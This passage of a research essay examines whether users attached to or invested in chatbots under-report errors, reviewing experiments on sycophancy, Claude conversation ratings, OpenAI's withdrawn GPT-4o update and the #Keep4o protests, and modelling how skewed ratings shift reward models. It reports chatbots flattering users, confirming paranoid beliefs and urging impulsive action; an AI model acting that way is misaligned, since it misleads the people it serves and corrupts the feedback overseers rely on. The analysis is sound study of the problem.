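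The subject of the failure may also matter. Einwiller and colleagues gave people who cared about social responsibility bad financial news about a company. They suggest that even moderately bad news about the company's ethics might have turned these people against it more than other people, because it would have undermined their reason for identifying with the company. If so, someone who loves a chatbot for its warmth might excuse a wrong date but immediately report a cold reply. The company would then get plenty of feedback from this user about tone but little about accuracy.

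Attachment is more likely to increase reports when the failure is obvious, the user blames the company and a complaint seems likely to help. Grégoire and Fisher define betrayal as a belief that the firm has intentionally broken the norms of the relationship. Withdrawing a favourite model fits that definition much better than giving a wrong answer. Users can see that the model is gone and know that the company chose to remove it, and the company could bring it back. A wrong answer is usually unintentional, and a thumbs-down seldom brings a reply. The same loyal users might therefore protest loudly when a company changes its chatbot and still leave many of its mistakes unreported.

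## Experiments and surveys with people who use AI

Studies of managers, believers and fans are only indirect evidence of how chatbot users behave. A direct test would randomly give some participants a stake in a chatbot, show everyone the same mistakes and count who reports them. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment, but researchers have run parts of it. Some have made people more attached to a chatbot or let them customise one. Others have varied how often an AI tool fails or how readily it agrees with people.

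### Making people more attached

The closest experiment is in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, by Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025). They had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make it act anywhere from cold and formal to warm, chatty about itself and as if it wanted a relationship. They randomly assigned each person to one of five settings, so people's preferences could not determine who got a warm chatbot.

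The table gives the average difference between people with the warm settings and people with the cold ones, in points out of 100.

| Measure | Warm minus cold |
|---|---|
| Feeling understood by the chatbot | +10.3 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Relying on the chatbot | +2.7 |
| Rating it engaging | +7.4 |
| Rating it likeable | +5.4 |
| Rating it helpful | +0.2 |

The warm chatbot made people more attached to it, but they did not find it more helpful. The 95% confidence interval for the effect on helpfulness was −1.9 to +2.3 points, so a large effect is unlikely. The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal matters or British politics. Those who discussed personal matters relied on the chatbot 8.6 points more but rated it 4.3 points less helpful. Personal problems may be harder to help with, but greater reliance did not prevent the lower ratings.

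People did not become more generous to the warm chatbot over time either. They rated it 11 points more engaging than the cold one in the first conversation, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Letting the chatbot draw on earlier conversations made no detectable difference to any of these ratings.

This is evidence against the idea that attachment makes people overrate everything a chatbot does. It is weaker evidence on whether attachment makes people overlook errors. Nobody independently graded each version's help, so if the warm version was slightly worse, equal ratings would conceal some leniency. A person can also rate a conversation 70 out of 100 and still have overlooked a wrong date. To test for this, Kirk and colleagues could have ended the month by showing all participants the same prewritten answers, some of them wrong, presented as the work of their own chatbot.

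### Customising a chatbot or making something with it

Researchers can randomly assign effort more easily than attachment. *The Adaptation Paradox* (Brandt and Wang, 2025) reports an experiment with 162 Americans. Some described an avatar for their chatbot, such as a wise old owl in reading glasses, and an image model drew it. Others picked one of seven ready-made animals, and the rest had no avatar. Everyone then chatted with the chatbot for ten minutes and rated it on five-point scales.

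People who had created an avatar reported more rapport than people who had picked one (3.96 against 3.53, or about half a standard deviation). But neither group differed significantly from people with no avatar, so picking one from a gallery may have lowered rapport, rather than creating one raising it. Avatars had no significant effect on trust or satisfaction. The sample was large enough to detect a medium-sized effect but could easily have missed a small one. Describing an owl also takes far less work than the subscriber's two years of refining prompts.

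Other evidence on customisation is mixed. *Can IKEA effect promote empathy for agents?* (2023) cites a study in which customising a chatbot had no direct effect on trust. Yet some participants in *I wanted it to feel more personal* (2026) described their customised chatbots as more reliable and trustworthy because they had set the preferences and boundaries themselves. The paper warns that this trust may not reflect better performance. The trust could come from effort justification, or the instructions could have improved the answers. Giving one person's finished instructions to someone else would help separate these explanations, because both people would get any improvement but only one would have done the work.

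People can become invested in AI-made images and text as well as in the tool that makes them. For *Public Opinions About Copyright for AI-Generated Art*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Redmiles (2024) held an art competition with 432 people and the image generator DALL-E 3. Some participants made an image and rated it. The researchers randomly divided the others into "invested" evaluators, who made their own image before rating four by strangers, and "uninvested" evaluators, who only rated strangers' images. When the scores decided who won a prize, people judged their own images much more favourably than other people's.

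The creators of the ten best-rated images each received $25, so either pride or wanting the money could explain the result. People had also generated as many images as they liked and entered their favourite, which probably suited their taste. The comparison between the two groups of evaluators is more useful for studying commitment to an AI tool, because both groups rated strangers' images but only one had worked with the generator. However, the prize also gave that group a reason to mark down their rivals. Without a prize, the same design could show whether working with a generator makes people rate its images more favourably.

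People don't always favour what they have made with AI. In *Made in the Image of the Creator?*, Carson, Hanel and Van Tilburg (2026) asked 250 British adults to recall one creative work they had made alone and one they had made with AI. Participants rated the AI-assisted work lower on seven-point scales for quality (4.92 against 5.38), effort (3.86 against 5.39) and how much of their love it contained (3.92 against 5.60). They also felt slightly more guilt and shame about it.

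Carson and colleagues reject effort as the explanation for their findings, although less effort and a lower rating might seem to fit the IKEA effect. The study can't show whether people overrate AI-assisted work, because participants compared two different works of their own and no outsider judged either. It suggests that someone can use an AI tool regularly, as all the participants did, without being proud of the results.

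*Partnering with Generative AI* (2025) found that people felt more ownership of ideas when they led the process than when the model did. A user who drafts a report and asks a chatbot to polish it may be more protective of the result than one who asks the chatbot for a finished report. However, the first user would be defending her own work rather than the chatbot's.

### A taste for agreement

Experiments on sycophancy, an AI's tendency to agree with or flatter people at the expense of good advice, have found clear effects on ratings. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, people imagined being in a dispute in which users of an online forum had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either supported or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, 800 people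 talked to a chatbot, which the researchers had made either sycophantic or critical, about a real conflict in their lives.

People rated the supportive replies 9–15% higher in quality, a difference of 0.46 to 0.90 points on a seven-point scale. They became more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise or make amends. They often called the sycophantic chatbot "objective" or "fair", which suggests that many didn't realise it was flattering them.

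Nobody had a history with the chatbot they were rating, so these ratings show a preference for agreement rather than commitment bias. People in the live chats had a stake in their own side of the dispute, but the preference was at least as strong among those who only imagined one. None of the personal traits that Cheng and colleagues tested significantly changed the preference for supportive replies. This gives no sign that experienced AI users particularly like flattery, although general experience with AI is not the same as investment in one chatbot.

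The experiments had no neutral reply for comparison, so some of the gap may come from disliking criticism. Cheng and colleagues found that people often took supposedly neutral replies as approval. A better test for commitment bias would have people use one chatbot for a month before it criticised them. They should then rate it less harshly than newcomers would if they are committed to it, and just as harshly if they simply like agreement.

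### Becoming surer of a wrong answer

A user can also approve of a bad answer because the chatbot has misled her. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows how this can happen to someone who reasons perfectly well and isn't trying to defend anything.

Suppose a person sees the numbers 2-4-6 and has to work out the rule behind them. She thinks "even numbers going up by two" and "any even numbers" are equally likely, and mentions the first to a chatbot. The true rule is "any even numbers", but the chatbot offers 8-10-12 as a further example because it matches her guess. She assumes that the chatbot picks examples without regard to her guess. Few sequences fit the narrow rule, so on that assumption each one that does is much more likely under that rule than under the broad one. If it is ten times as likely, she correctly calculates that her odds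 on the narrow rule should rise from 1:1 to 10:1, and to 100:1 after a second such example.

Batista and Griffiths prove a general version. Let h be a possible rule, d₀ the first evidence, and d₁ an example that the chatbot picks to fit the user's guess. If users make guesses in proportion to how likely they think each rule is, then on average

E[p(h | d₀, d₁)] = p(h | d₀).

The examples appear exactly as often as users would expect from their existing beliefs, so the average belief in each rule stays the same and users as a group learn nothing. But each user who keeps receiving examples that fit one guess becomes increasingly certain of it.

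The researchers tested this with 557 people, who played three rounds of the number game with GPT-5.1. In each round, they gave their best guess and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100.

| Examples the chatbot gave | People who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Even numbers that contradicted the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Even numbers that fitted the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
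| Whatever the unmodified chatbot chose | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People with the unmodified chatbot found the rule about a fifth as often as those who saw random examples, and ended up slightly more confident. Among people who used a version that praised their thinking but had no instructions about examples, 11.8% found the rule, so praise does not seem to be the main cause of the harm. The confidence figures are slightly less reliable because 16% of the people who saw random examples left without giving a final rating, compared with 2% of those whose examples fitted their guess.

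This is misjudgment rather than commitment bias, because the median participant spent only 5.4 minutes on the study and had no reason to protect the chatbot's reputation. The researchers did not ask people to rate the chatbot, but someone who is wrongly sure of an answer has no reason to click thumbs-down. If the subscriber asked, "I have 60 days to appeal, don't I?", she might have come away more confident and just as wrong.

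The same process could look like commitment bias in a company's data. A two-year subscriber has had many more chances than a newcomer to come to believe false things, so she might report fewer errors even if her investment had no effect on her judgment. Batista and Griffiths could test this by showing each participant's conversation to someone who had not taken part. If the reader became just as sure of the wrong rule, taking part would not be the cause of the participant's certainty.

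### Whether people forgive an AI's errors

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), participants saw an AI tool make one, three or five errors in producing diagrams, then bid for the chance to use it to earn money. The average bid fell from $0.27 after one error to $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. Errors on easy tasks did not reduce bids more than errors on hard ones. Because the experiment controlled which errors participants saw, adding a group who had already spent a week with the tool would show whether investment weakens the reaction to errors.

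It's less clear whether people forgive a chatbot more readily if it seems human. Cheng and colleagues wrote some replies in a warm, humanlike style and others in a neutral, machinelike one, and found that style had no significant effect on ratings of quality. But people rated a reply 0.64 points higher when told it came from a human than when told the same reply came from an AI, a difference about as large as the effect of flattery.

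*Human-Robot Interaction and Perceived Irrationality* (2024) reports that 54.8% of participants were less forgiving of a robot's errors than of a human's, while 25.8% were more forgiving of the robot. These percentages are consistent with a sample of only 31 people. Most participants also said they trusted the robot more after it admitted its mistakes and apologised. A chatbot that apologises well might therefore receive fewer complaints from both new and loyal users.

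The type of error may matter too. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) asked people how they would react to different mistakes by a chatbot. Forty percent described a biased answer as a minor error. When the chatbot had made something up, people talked more about adjusting their trust and changing how they used it. But imagining a mistake by a stranger's chatbot is very different from finding one in an answer one has relied on.

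Some heavy users look for failures. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from July to December 2025 on a large Reddit forum about ChatGPT. People described catching flattery by asking the same question in different ways, comparing answers from other chatbots and asking about things they already knew. One person who relied heavily on ChatGPT for a start-up suggested bad business ideas to see whether it would object, and complained that it approved of them all.

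That person had a lot invested in ChatGPT and still publicly reported its failure, much as Hirschman's account of loyalty would predict. But people who never notice flattery don't post about catching it, so we can't tell from the forum how common it is for users to notice. Noshin and colleagues also found people who wanted a supportive chatbot because they were lonely or dealing with trauma. Some of them may recognise the flattery and approve of it anyway, in which case their approval would reflect a preference for agreement rather than a misjudgment.

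### What attachment surveys measure

Surveys can reach people who have used a chatbot for years, but they can't easily show what caused those people's opinions. For *Do Attachment Styles Shape ChatGPT Usage?* (2026), Wang, Li and colleagues at the University of Washington surveyed 168 frequent ChatGPT users aged 18 to 25 and analysed 19,930 messages from some of them. They used questions about romantic partners to measure attachment anxiety, a tendency to fear abandonment and seek reassurance.

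People who were more anxious trusted ChatGPT more. Each additional standard deviation of anxiety was associated with 0.27 standard deviations more trust, after the researchers accounted for age, gender, frequency of use and attachment avoidance (discomfort with closeness). People who were more avoidant trusted it less. Anxious people were also more likely to say that ChatGPT understood them or gave them emotional relief.

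The survey measured how people relate to partners, not how attached they are to ChatGPT. Someone who craves reassurance may bond with a chatbot and trust its answers for the same reason, without the bond causing the trust. The researchers measured trust with a single question about whether ChatGPT provides accurate information, and did not check whether anxious people missed more errors. A short test with some false answers would have shown whether their trust was misplaced.

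The number of messages people sent was not related to their anxiety or avoidance, so message counts may be a poor stand-in for attachment, like the flight counts in Grégoire and Fisher's survey.

### The missing experiment

A proper test would need to combine parts of these studies. Researchers could give two chatbots the same model but different names, and assign each participant to one at random. For four weeks, some participants would invest in their chatbot in one of three ways: paying for it out of their study fee, spending several hours writing instructions for it, or recommending it to other participants. Comparing these groups would show which form of investment matters.

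Each investor would have a randomly assigned partner, who would receive the same finished chatbot and read the same conversations without paying, writing or recommending anything. The two would have nearly the same evidence about the chatbot's quality, so a difference between them would be hard to attribute to learned trust.

The researchers would then show everyone the same 40 answers, having planted errors in 20 of them. Some errors would be easy to check, like a wrong tax deadline, and others more debatable, like poor advice about a quarrel. Half the answers, chosen at random, would carry the name of the participant's own chatbot, and the rest would carry the name of the other. Participants could click thumbs-up, thumbs-down or nothing, as they can in a real product. Nobody could tell from the answer itself which chatbot had produced it.

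Let I be the share of planted errors that investors report, and P the share that their partners report. The effect of commitment is

(P_own − I_own) − (P_other − I_other).

If partners report 50% of the errors under either name, while investors report 38% under their own chatbot's name and 47% under the other, the effect is 12 − 3 = 9 percentage points. The remaining 3 points would reflect something more general, such as tiredness after four weeks of extra work. Other explanations predict different patterns:

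| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Commitment bias | Investors report fewer errors than their partners do, mainly under their own chatbot's name |
| General leniency | Investors give fewer thumbs-down under both names, to correct answers as well as wrong ones |
| Learned trust | Investors and partners both report fewer errors under the name of the chatbot they know |
| Taste for agreement | Everyone reports fewer errors in flattering answers, whatever the name |

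To tell whether invested users miss an error or notice it and don't report it, researchers could put a link to a reliable source beside each AI answer and record who opens it. A user who reads the correct answer there and still doesn't click thumbs-down has probably noticed the error, while one who never opens the link may just have trusted the AI's answer.

If each person judged one error, the study would need about 385 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in reporting from 50% to 40%. Having each person judge 20 errors would reduce that number, though comparing the two names would raise it. A study of this size is realistic, since Kirk and colleagues recruited over 2,000 people for four weeks and 89% finished. The researchers should also test the people who stop using their chatbot, to rule out selection effects.

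Assigning people an investment differs slightly from letting them choose one, although reminding participants that they had a free choice made no detectable difference in the large replication by Vaidis and colleagues. The experiment's short length is a bigger problem. A clear effect after four weeks would be strong evidence of commitment bias, but finding no effect would not rule out a bias that takes two years to develop.

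## Ratings and protests by users of deployed chatbots

Chatbot companies already collect feedback from people who have used one system for years. But nobody randomly assigned these people to grow attached to Claude or to build a business around GPT-4o, so the companies' records show what users approve of and complain about more clearly than they show why.

### What Claude's users approved of

Sharma and colleagues had access to more than half a million user-rated Claude conversations. They looked for ones that could lead someone to believe something false, adopt a moral judgment that wasn't their own, or act against their own values. In some, Claude wrote "CONFIRMED" when people described relatives and government agencies spying on them. In others, it called someone's partner toxic after hearing only one side of the story, or wrote complete texts to a romantic interest and said how many hours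 to wait before sending them.

Claude Opus 4.5 read the conversations and graded each risk as none, mild, moderate or severe. On a test set of 50 conversations, its grades exactly matched a human's 74% of the time and were within one level 96% of the time.

The researchers measured how common these risks were in a random sample of 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025. According to Anthropic's summary, about 1 in 1,300 carried a severe risk to beliefs, 1 in 2,100 to value judgments and 1 in 6,000 to actions. Claude also graded emotional attachment, which was mild in about 1 in 150 conversations and severe in about 1 in 1,200. In a severe case, the user might say they no longer knew who they were without the chatbot.

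The ratings come from a separate set of 563,612 conversations from October 2024 to November 2025, and users gave a thumbs-up to 79.8% of them. The table shows whether the positivity rate was above or below that baseline in conversations with a moderate or severe risk, and how it differed when the user's words suggested that the harm had already occurred.

| What the conversation could distort | Conversations that carried the risk | Conversations with signs of actual harm |
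|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Above baseline | Above baseline |
| Value judgments | Above baseline | Below baseline |
| Actions | Above baseline | Below baseline |

People therefore tended to approve of these conversations unless they came to regret what they had done. Those who had adopted a false belief mostly had no regrets and continued to approve.

The right-hand column is less informative than it looks, because the researchers identified harm partly from expressions of approval or regret. A user who told Claude "you've opened my eyes" showed signs of having adopted a belief, and one who said of a message they had sent that "it wasn't me" showed signs of regretting an action. It is unsurprising that users who expressed approval clicked thumbs-up and those who expressed regret clicked thumbs-down. The result for value judgments is the least reliable, because the researchers never found a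 real example to test that part of the classifier on.

Still, the result for beliefs fits what Batista and Griffiths found in their number game. People who have become surer of a wrong answer don't notice anything wrong to report, while some of the people who regretted sending messages Claude wrote came back to complain.

### Why the Claude ratings don't settle the matter

None of this shows that attached users are more lenient. Claude graded attachment in the rated conversations, but Sharma and colleagues did not publish the share of positive ratings by level of attachment. They could calculate it from their existing data, but a high share among attached users would be hard to interpret because conversations with strong attachment were also more likely to carry the risks found in conversations that users in general rated favorably. Attached users might click thumbs-up more often because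 they received more of the answers that users generally like.

The researchers found the same pattern in every subject area, so it does not arise just because people rate relationship advice more generously than computer code. Timing could explain part of it, though, because risky conversations and thumbs-up both became more common during 2025. The monthly positivity rate rose from 72.8% in December 2024 to 83.7% in October 2025, but the researchers compared risky conversations with a baseline for the entire period. In the extreme case where every risky conversation dated from June 2025 or later, they would have scored about 3 points above the baseline even if users liked them no better than other conversations from the same months. Comparing conversations within each month would remove this problem.

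The rise in the positivity rate shows why clicks should be used cautiously as a measure of leniency. The share of thumbs-down fell by two-fifths in ten months. Perhaps users grew more forgiving, but Anthropic also released new models during that time, and the rated conversations shifted from software toward personal topics. As models make fewer basic mistakes, people who clicked only to report them may also stop clicking. Sharma and colleagues say they cannot separate these explanations.

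The study has two other limits as evidence about whether users report failures. The researchers treated each rating as applying to the whole conversation, so a thumbs-up could mean that the user liked nine answers and overlooked or forgave a tenth. They also could not know how the same user would have rated a better answer. A person who approved of Claude's harsh judgment of her husband might have approved even more of a balanced one.

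A separate test in the same paper suggests that people needn't be invested to prefer some of these answers. The researchers used Claude to write 360 conversations in which a user invites a risky answer, then scored possible answers with a preference model (also called a reward model). In one conversation, a tired and hungry person with a report due asks Claude to decide what they should do next. The preference model gave 0.838 to an answer that ordered them to eat and then work for 45 minutes, and −0.139 to one that gave similar advice but left the decision to them. The preference model has no history with the chatbot, so its score cannot reflect loyalty, although the data it was trained on might. Across all 360 conversations, choosing the highest-scoring answers did not much change how common risky ones were. The users' clicks favoured risky answers more, but the two results are not directly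 comparable because the clicks came from real conversations and the scores from invented ones.

### An update that users liked and testers doubted

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025 included an additional reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its post-mortem, OpenAI explains that this signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new signal and these other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

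OpenAI published no measurement of the separate effect of the thumbs signal. It wrote that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and that this probably amplified the problem. The episode is therefore good evidence that adding user ratings can contribute to a bad result, but it doesn't show how much of the flattery came from them.

Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests looked good, but none of those it used to approve a release measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, however, had said that the model felt slightly off, and some were worried about its tone and style. OpenAI sided with the users, a decision it later called "the wrong call". After two days of monitoring usage and feedback, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, 27 April, and began to restore the previous version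 the next day.

The testers were experienced model designers, so they arguably had more reason than most users to want the update to succeed. Some of them still noticed a problem, but unlike most users, they had been asked by OpenAI to look for problems. Similarly, when Angelovski and colleagues paid managers for accuracy, the managers stopped favouring the people they had hired. Paying raters for accuracy or asking them to look for problems may reduce commitment bias, even when they have a stake in the product.

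OpenAI published no comparison of new and long-term users, so the trial offers no direct evidence of commitment bias. The preference for agreement that Cheng and colleagues found in their experiments is enough to explain why people liked the update. Nobody had used this version for long, although some trial users may have been attached to ChatGPT in general.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement about the withdrawal, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That could help with flattery, which people may tire of, but not necessarily with commitment bias. A company can measure long-term satisfaction only among users who stayed, and they are also the ones who have invested the most. Relying on their feedback instead of first impressions could therefore introduce a new distortion.

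### Losing GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and took GPT-4o away from most users. Many protested, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. OpenAI then removed it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, along with three other models, as reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). Business and education customers could still use GPT-4o inside custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

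Both removals drew complaints from people who were heavily invested in one model. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English-language posts on X with the hashtag #Keep4o from 6 to 14 August 2025. Two researchers read every post and marked it for ten kinds of dependence. About 27% of the posts (402) expressed relational attachment, for instance by describing GPT-4o as a friend. About 13% (192) described depending on it for work, and 93 posts expressed both.

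These percentages are shares of posts, not people. The posts came from 381 accounts, and the ten busiest wrote 28% of them. The division between attachment and work is also rough. The two groups together contain 501 posts, but Lai reports 611 with at least one of the ten codes. Lai lists one-sided emotional bonds under work dependence in the codebook but counts them as relational in the findings. More than half of the posts received no code, so it would be wrong to say that the protest came mainly from people in love with a chatbot.

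Naito (2025), in *The GPT-4o Shock*, found attachment far more often. Naito collected 150 posts from 8 and 9 August, mostly from X, and classified 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones as expressions of attachment. Naito classified only six of the 150 posts as comparisons of the models' performance.

Naito's method probably inflated the first figure and lowered the second, because each post could go into only one category and ambiguous posts went into the more emotional one. A post that mourned GPT-4o and also complained about GPT-5's mistakes would probably count as attachment. Naito and GPT-5, the model that people were complaining about, coded the posts. They disagreed on 18% of them, and Naito made the final decision.

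The gap between the languages is harder to dismiss, since the same rules applied to both. Naito attributes it to a stronger emphasis on relationships in Japanese culture. English speakers more often protested or joked, but they may have been equally attached. A company that searched for words of affection to find its attached users could miss many of them.

When OpenAI announced the final retirement of GPT-4o, one reason it gave was that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. That figure may make the protesters look like a smaller minority than they were, because only paying subscribers could choose the model. If the 0.1% is a share of all users, and one user in twenty was a paying subscriber, then 2% of those who could choose GPT-4o did so. The figure also leaves out anyone who had quit ChatGPT in August. Still, it shows that most users had moved on.

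### Complaints about the replacement

The protesters reported many failures, nearly all of them in GPT-5. People who used GPT-4o for work said they had spent a long time learning its quirks and adjusting their prompts to it. They found GPT-5 less creative, less sensitive to nuance and unreliable for complicated professional tasks, according to Lai. Some also disliked its manner, and one wrote that they didn't care whether the new model was smarter, because "a lot of smart people are assholes."

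The posts contain almost no evidence of how these people had responded to GPT-4o's mistakes. None of Lai's ten codes covered these mistakes, and someone campaigning to save a model has little reason to list its faults in public. A protester might often have clicked thumbs-down on GPT-4o's answers and still wanted it back, just as Martin's followers could reject a claim without rejecting its source.

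Anger about the switch may also have influenced the complaints about GPT-5. Lai found that posts that mentioned losing a choice contained language about users' rights, consent or a say in decisions more often than other posts did (27.7% against 14.9%). Among the 31 posts that used words such as "forced" or "imposed", the share was 52%. Language about grief and friendship showed no such pattern. Part of this result is unsurprising, because choice and rights are closely related topics. But it suggests that many people were objecting to how OpenAI had made the change, which is a complaint about the company rather than about the model's answers.

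A thumbs-down does not show whether a user disliked the answer or resented the loss of an older model. A person who resents losing GPT-4o could give a thumbs-down to a good answer from GPT-5. If many users did this, a company comparing the two models' ratings would underestimate the new one. It might then train the new model to resemble the old one in ways unrelated to the quality of its answers. The damage would be greatest in the months after the old model is replaced.

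### Comparing the models without their names

People could also have been right about GPT-5. One way to test this is to hide the models' names, so that loyalty to a name cannot affect the choice. VentureBeat's *This website lets you blind test GPT-5 vs GPT-4o* describes a site that an anonymous developer built for this purpose. Visitors saw pairs of answers to the same prompt, picked the one they preferred from each pair, and learned at the end which model they had favoured. The results people posted on social media were divided.

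Those results are weak evidence in either direction. People chose whether to post, and someone who had spent a week campaigning for GPT-4o might not want to announce picking GPT-5. The site also used GPT-5 without its slower reasoning mode, and single answers to standard prompts leave out most of what the protesters said they valued, such as the model's manner over a long conversation.

Surge AI, which supplies human evaluations of AI, designed a more thorough comparison. Its evaluators wrote a prompt and received answers from both models, labelled only A and B, with the labels shuffled for each conversation. They judged 13 aspects of each model's personality, including tone and emotional intelligence, and explained every judgment. They then rated their overall preference on a seven-point scale.

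Researchers could run the same procedure on the protesters, who would compare the two models once with the names hidden and once with the names shown. If GPT-4o won by more when its name was shown, the difference would estimate how much loyalty to the name added to its lead. However, a person who has talked to GPT-4o every day for a year may recognise it within two sentences, even with its name hidden. The researchers would therefore have to ask participants to guess which model was which and look separately at those who guessed wrong.

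Data from Scale AI provide some evidence that people had reasons to dislike GPT-5 besides missing GPT-4o. Scale's Showdown ranking draws on users' choices between pairs of answers from different models, and GPT-5 did surprisingly badly. Users liked its answers less the more it reasoned. Scale then asked people to write prompts and compare answers purely as an evaluation, and GPT-5 still frequently lost. The comparisons were with other language models in general, so they do not show that GPT-4o was better. But these people were not campaigning to save a model, which makes it less likely that the protesters' complaints about quality were only an excuse.

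### The protesters' answer

Many protesters would reject the question of whether attachment had distorted their judgment. They felt that they had lost something that worked, and that others were calling them "attached" to avoid listening to them. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes whose author said that GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. On X, one person insisted that the bond between people and AI was neither a bug nor a flaw. Another said that the sudden loss of GPT-4o was a huge blow to their creative business.

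Much of this is right. Warmth is a property of the answers, and a person who wants comfort can reasonably prefer a warm model to a cold but slightly more accurate one. Someone who has spent months adapting prompts to a model loses something when it disappears, even if the new one is better for a person starting fresh. Attachment that comes from good service is no reason to discount what people say. OpenAI seems to have accepted part of the argument. It reports that users' feedback directly shaped its next two models, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, with a better personality, more support for creative work, and controls for warmth and enthusiasm.

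A company's decision to give way does not prove that its critics were correct, since it also had subscriptions to protect. The protesters are the best authorities on whether a conversation comforted them, but they have no special insight into whether a medical claim in it was true. The Claude users who had adopted false beliefs were satisfied too. A comforting conversation may also bring no lasting benefit. Sharma and colleagues cite two randomised trials of sustained conversation with AI, neither of which found a clear long-term gain in wellbeing. Those results are averages, so an individual who says that a chatbot got them through a bad year may still be right.

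Thumbs-up ratings are hard to use for training because one person can judge tone reliably and facts unreliably, and the button doesn't record which of the two they were rating. The Reddit author's thumbs-up might be good evidence that an answer was kind but much weaker evidence that it was accurate.

### When companion apps change

Users of companion apps had already been through similar losses. In 2023, Replika, an app that offers an AI friend or partner, removed erotic role-play. Lai reviews research in which users experienced the change as the death of their companion and a betrayal by the company. Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School studied the same update and found that users who felt their companion was no longer the same individual mourned it and thought less of the new version. Experiments supported the connection.

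Replika users' lower opinion of the updated chatbot is closer to the ratings problem than the protests on X are, because it concerns what people thought of the replacement. If someone values a chatbot as a particular individual, a new version can disappoint them however good its answers are. But Replika's update also removed something that many users wanted, so part of the lower opinion was deserved. A cleaner test would tell some attached users that the model had changed when it hadn't. Any drop in their ratings would come from the belief that they had lost the original.

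Another app, Soulmate, shut down. Some of its users tried to recreate their companions on other services, while others grieved for them as dead. Lai suggests that users' responses depend on where they think the companion's identity lies. Many of the #Keep4o protesters thought it lay in the model. One of them, who had named their chatbot Rui, wrote that without GPT-4o "he's not Rui." A person who believes this cannot take the companion to a competitor, so protest is the only way to get it back. Hirschman's theory also predicts protest in this case, since people complain more when they cannot easily leave.

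What a rating means also depends on what the user is attached to. The experiments on effort raised the possibility that users overvalue the personas they have created rather than the underlying model. But Sharma and colleagues found that in Claude conversations with moderate or severe attachment, the great majority of users were attached to the AI itself, and a smaller share to a character they had made up. Any leniency from this attachment could therefore apply directly to the model's answers, which the company trains on.

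### How few people are strongly attached

Strong attachment seems to be rare, but a small group can produce a large share of the data. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), Phang and colleagues at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab searched more than 3 million conversations for signs of emotional engagement and surveyed over 4,000 users. A small number of people accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional conversations. In the researchers' four-week trial of nearly 1,000 people, the heaviest users reported more dependence on ChatGPT. This is a correlation, and people already inclined to depend on a chatbot may have used it more.

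The figure of 1 in 1,200 for severe attachment to Claude is a share of conversations, not users. If attached people talk to Claude far more than others do, they make up an even smaller share of its users, but they could still supply a large share of the ratings. The ten busiest #Keep4o accounts were under 3% of the accounts in Lai's sample and wrote more than a quarter of the posts. Suppose that one chatbot user in a hundred is strongly attached and rates twenty times as many answers as any other user. That group would supply 20 of every 119 ratings, or about 17%.

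Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published how often users who are attached to its chatbot click the rating buttons. These users might click them often because they want to help a chatbot they love, or rarely because grading a friend feels wrong.

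## How lenient ratings change a trained model

A hypothetical example shows how invested users' ratings might affect a model. Suppose invested users are 20% of a chatbot's users but give 60% of its ratings, so each rates six times as many answers as other users do, on average. When they rate answers that contain a particular failure, such as the 60-day tax deadline, they mark them as bad 30% of the time, while other users do so 70% of the time. Suppose also that commitment bias explains the whole difference, so without it the invested users would also have marked these answers as bad 70% of the time.

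The company's data would then show a bad mark on

0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 70% = 46%

of the rated failures. If each user counted equally, the figure would be 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 70% = 62%, and without any bias it would be 70%. Two-thirds of the shortfall arises because the biased users rate so often.

The failure would still get worse ratings than a sound answer that users mark as bad 10% of the time. A reward model trained on these ratings would still penalise the wrong deadline, but too lightly. Training would favour the wrong answer only if something else about it appealed to people.

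### When the wrong answer gets the higher score

Suppose that people ask about appealing a tax assessment 40 days after it was made. The company shows many users two answers, a correct one that the 30-day deadline has passed and a wrong one that they have 60 days and a strong case, and asks which is better. Invested users pick the correct answer 30% of the time, and other users pick it 65% of the time. Invested users are 20% of all users but supply 60% of the comparisons, so the correct answer wins only 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 65% = 44% of them. It would win 58% if each user counted equally.

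The Bradley–Terry model, which turns a difference in reward scores into a probability, also works in reverse. If the correct answer wins a share p of the comparisons, a reward model that fits them exactly will score it higher than the wrong answer by

r(correct) − r(wrong) = log(p / (1 − p)),

where log is the natural logarithm. The gap is positive when p is above one half and negative when it is below.

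| Ratings used | Correct answer wins | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| No commitment bias | 65% | +0.62 |
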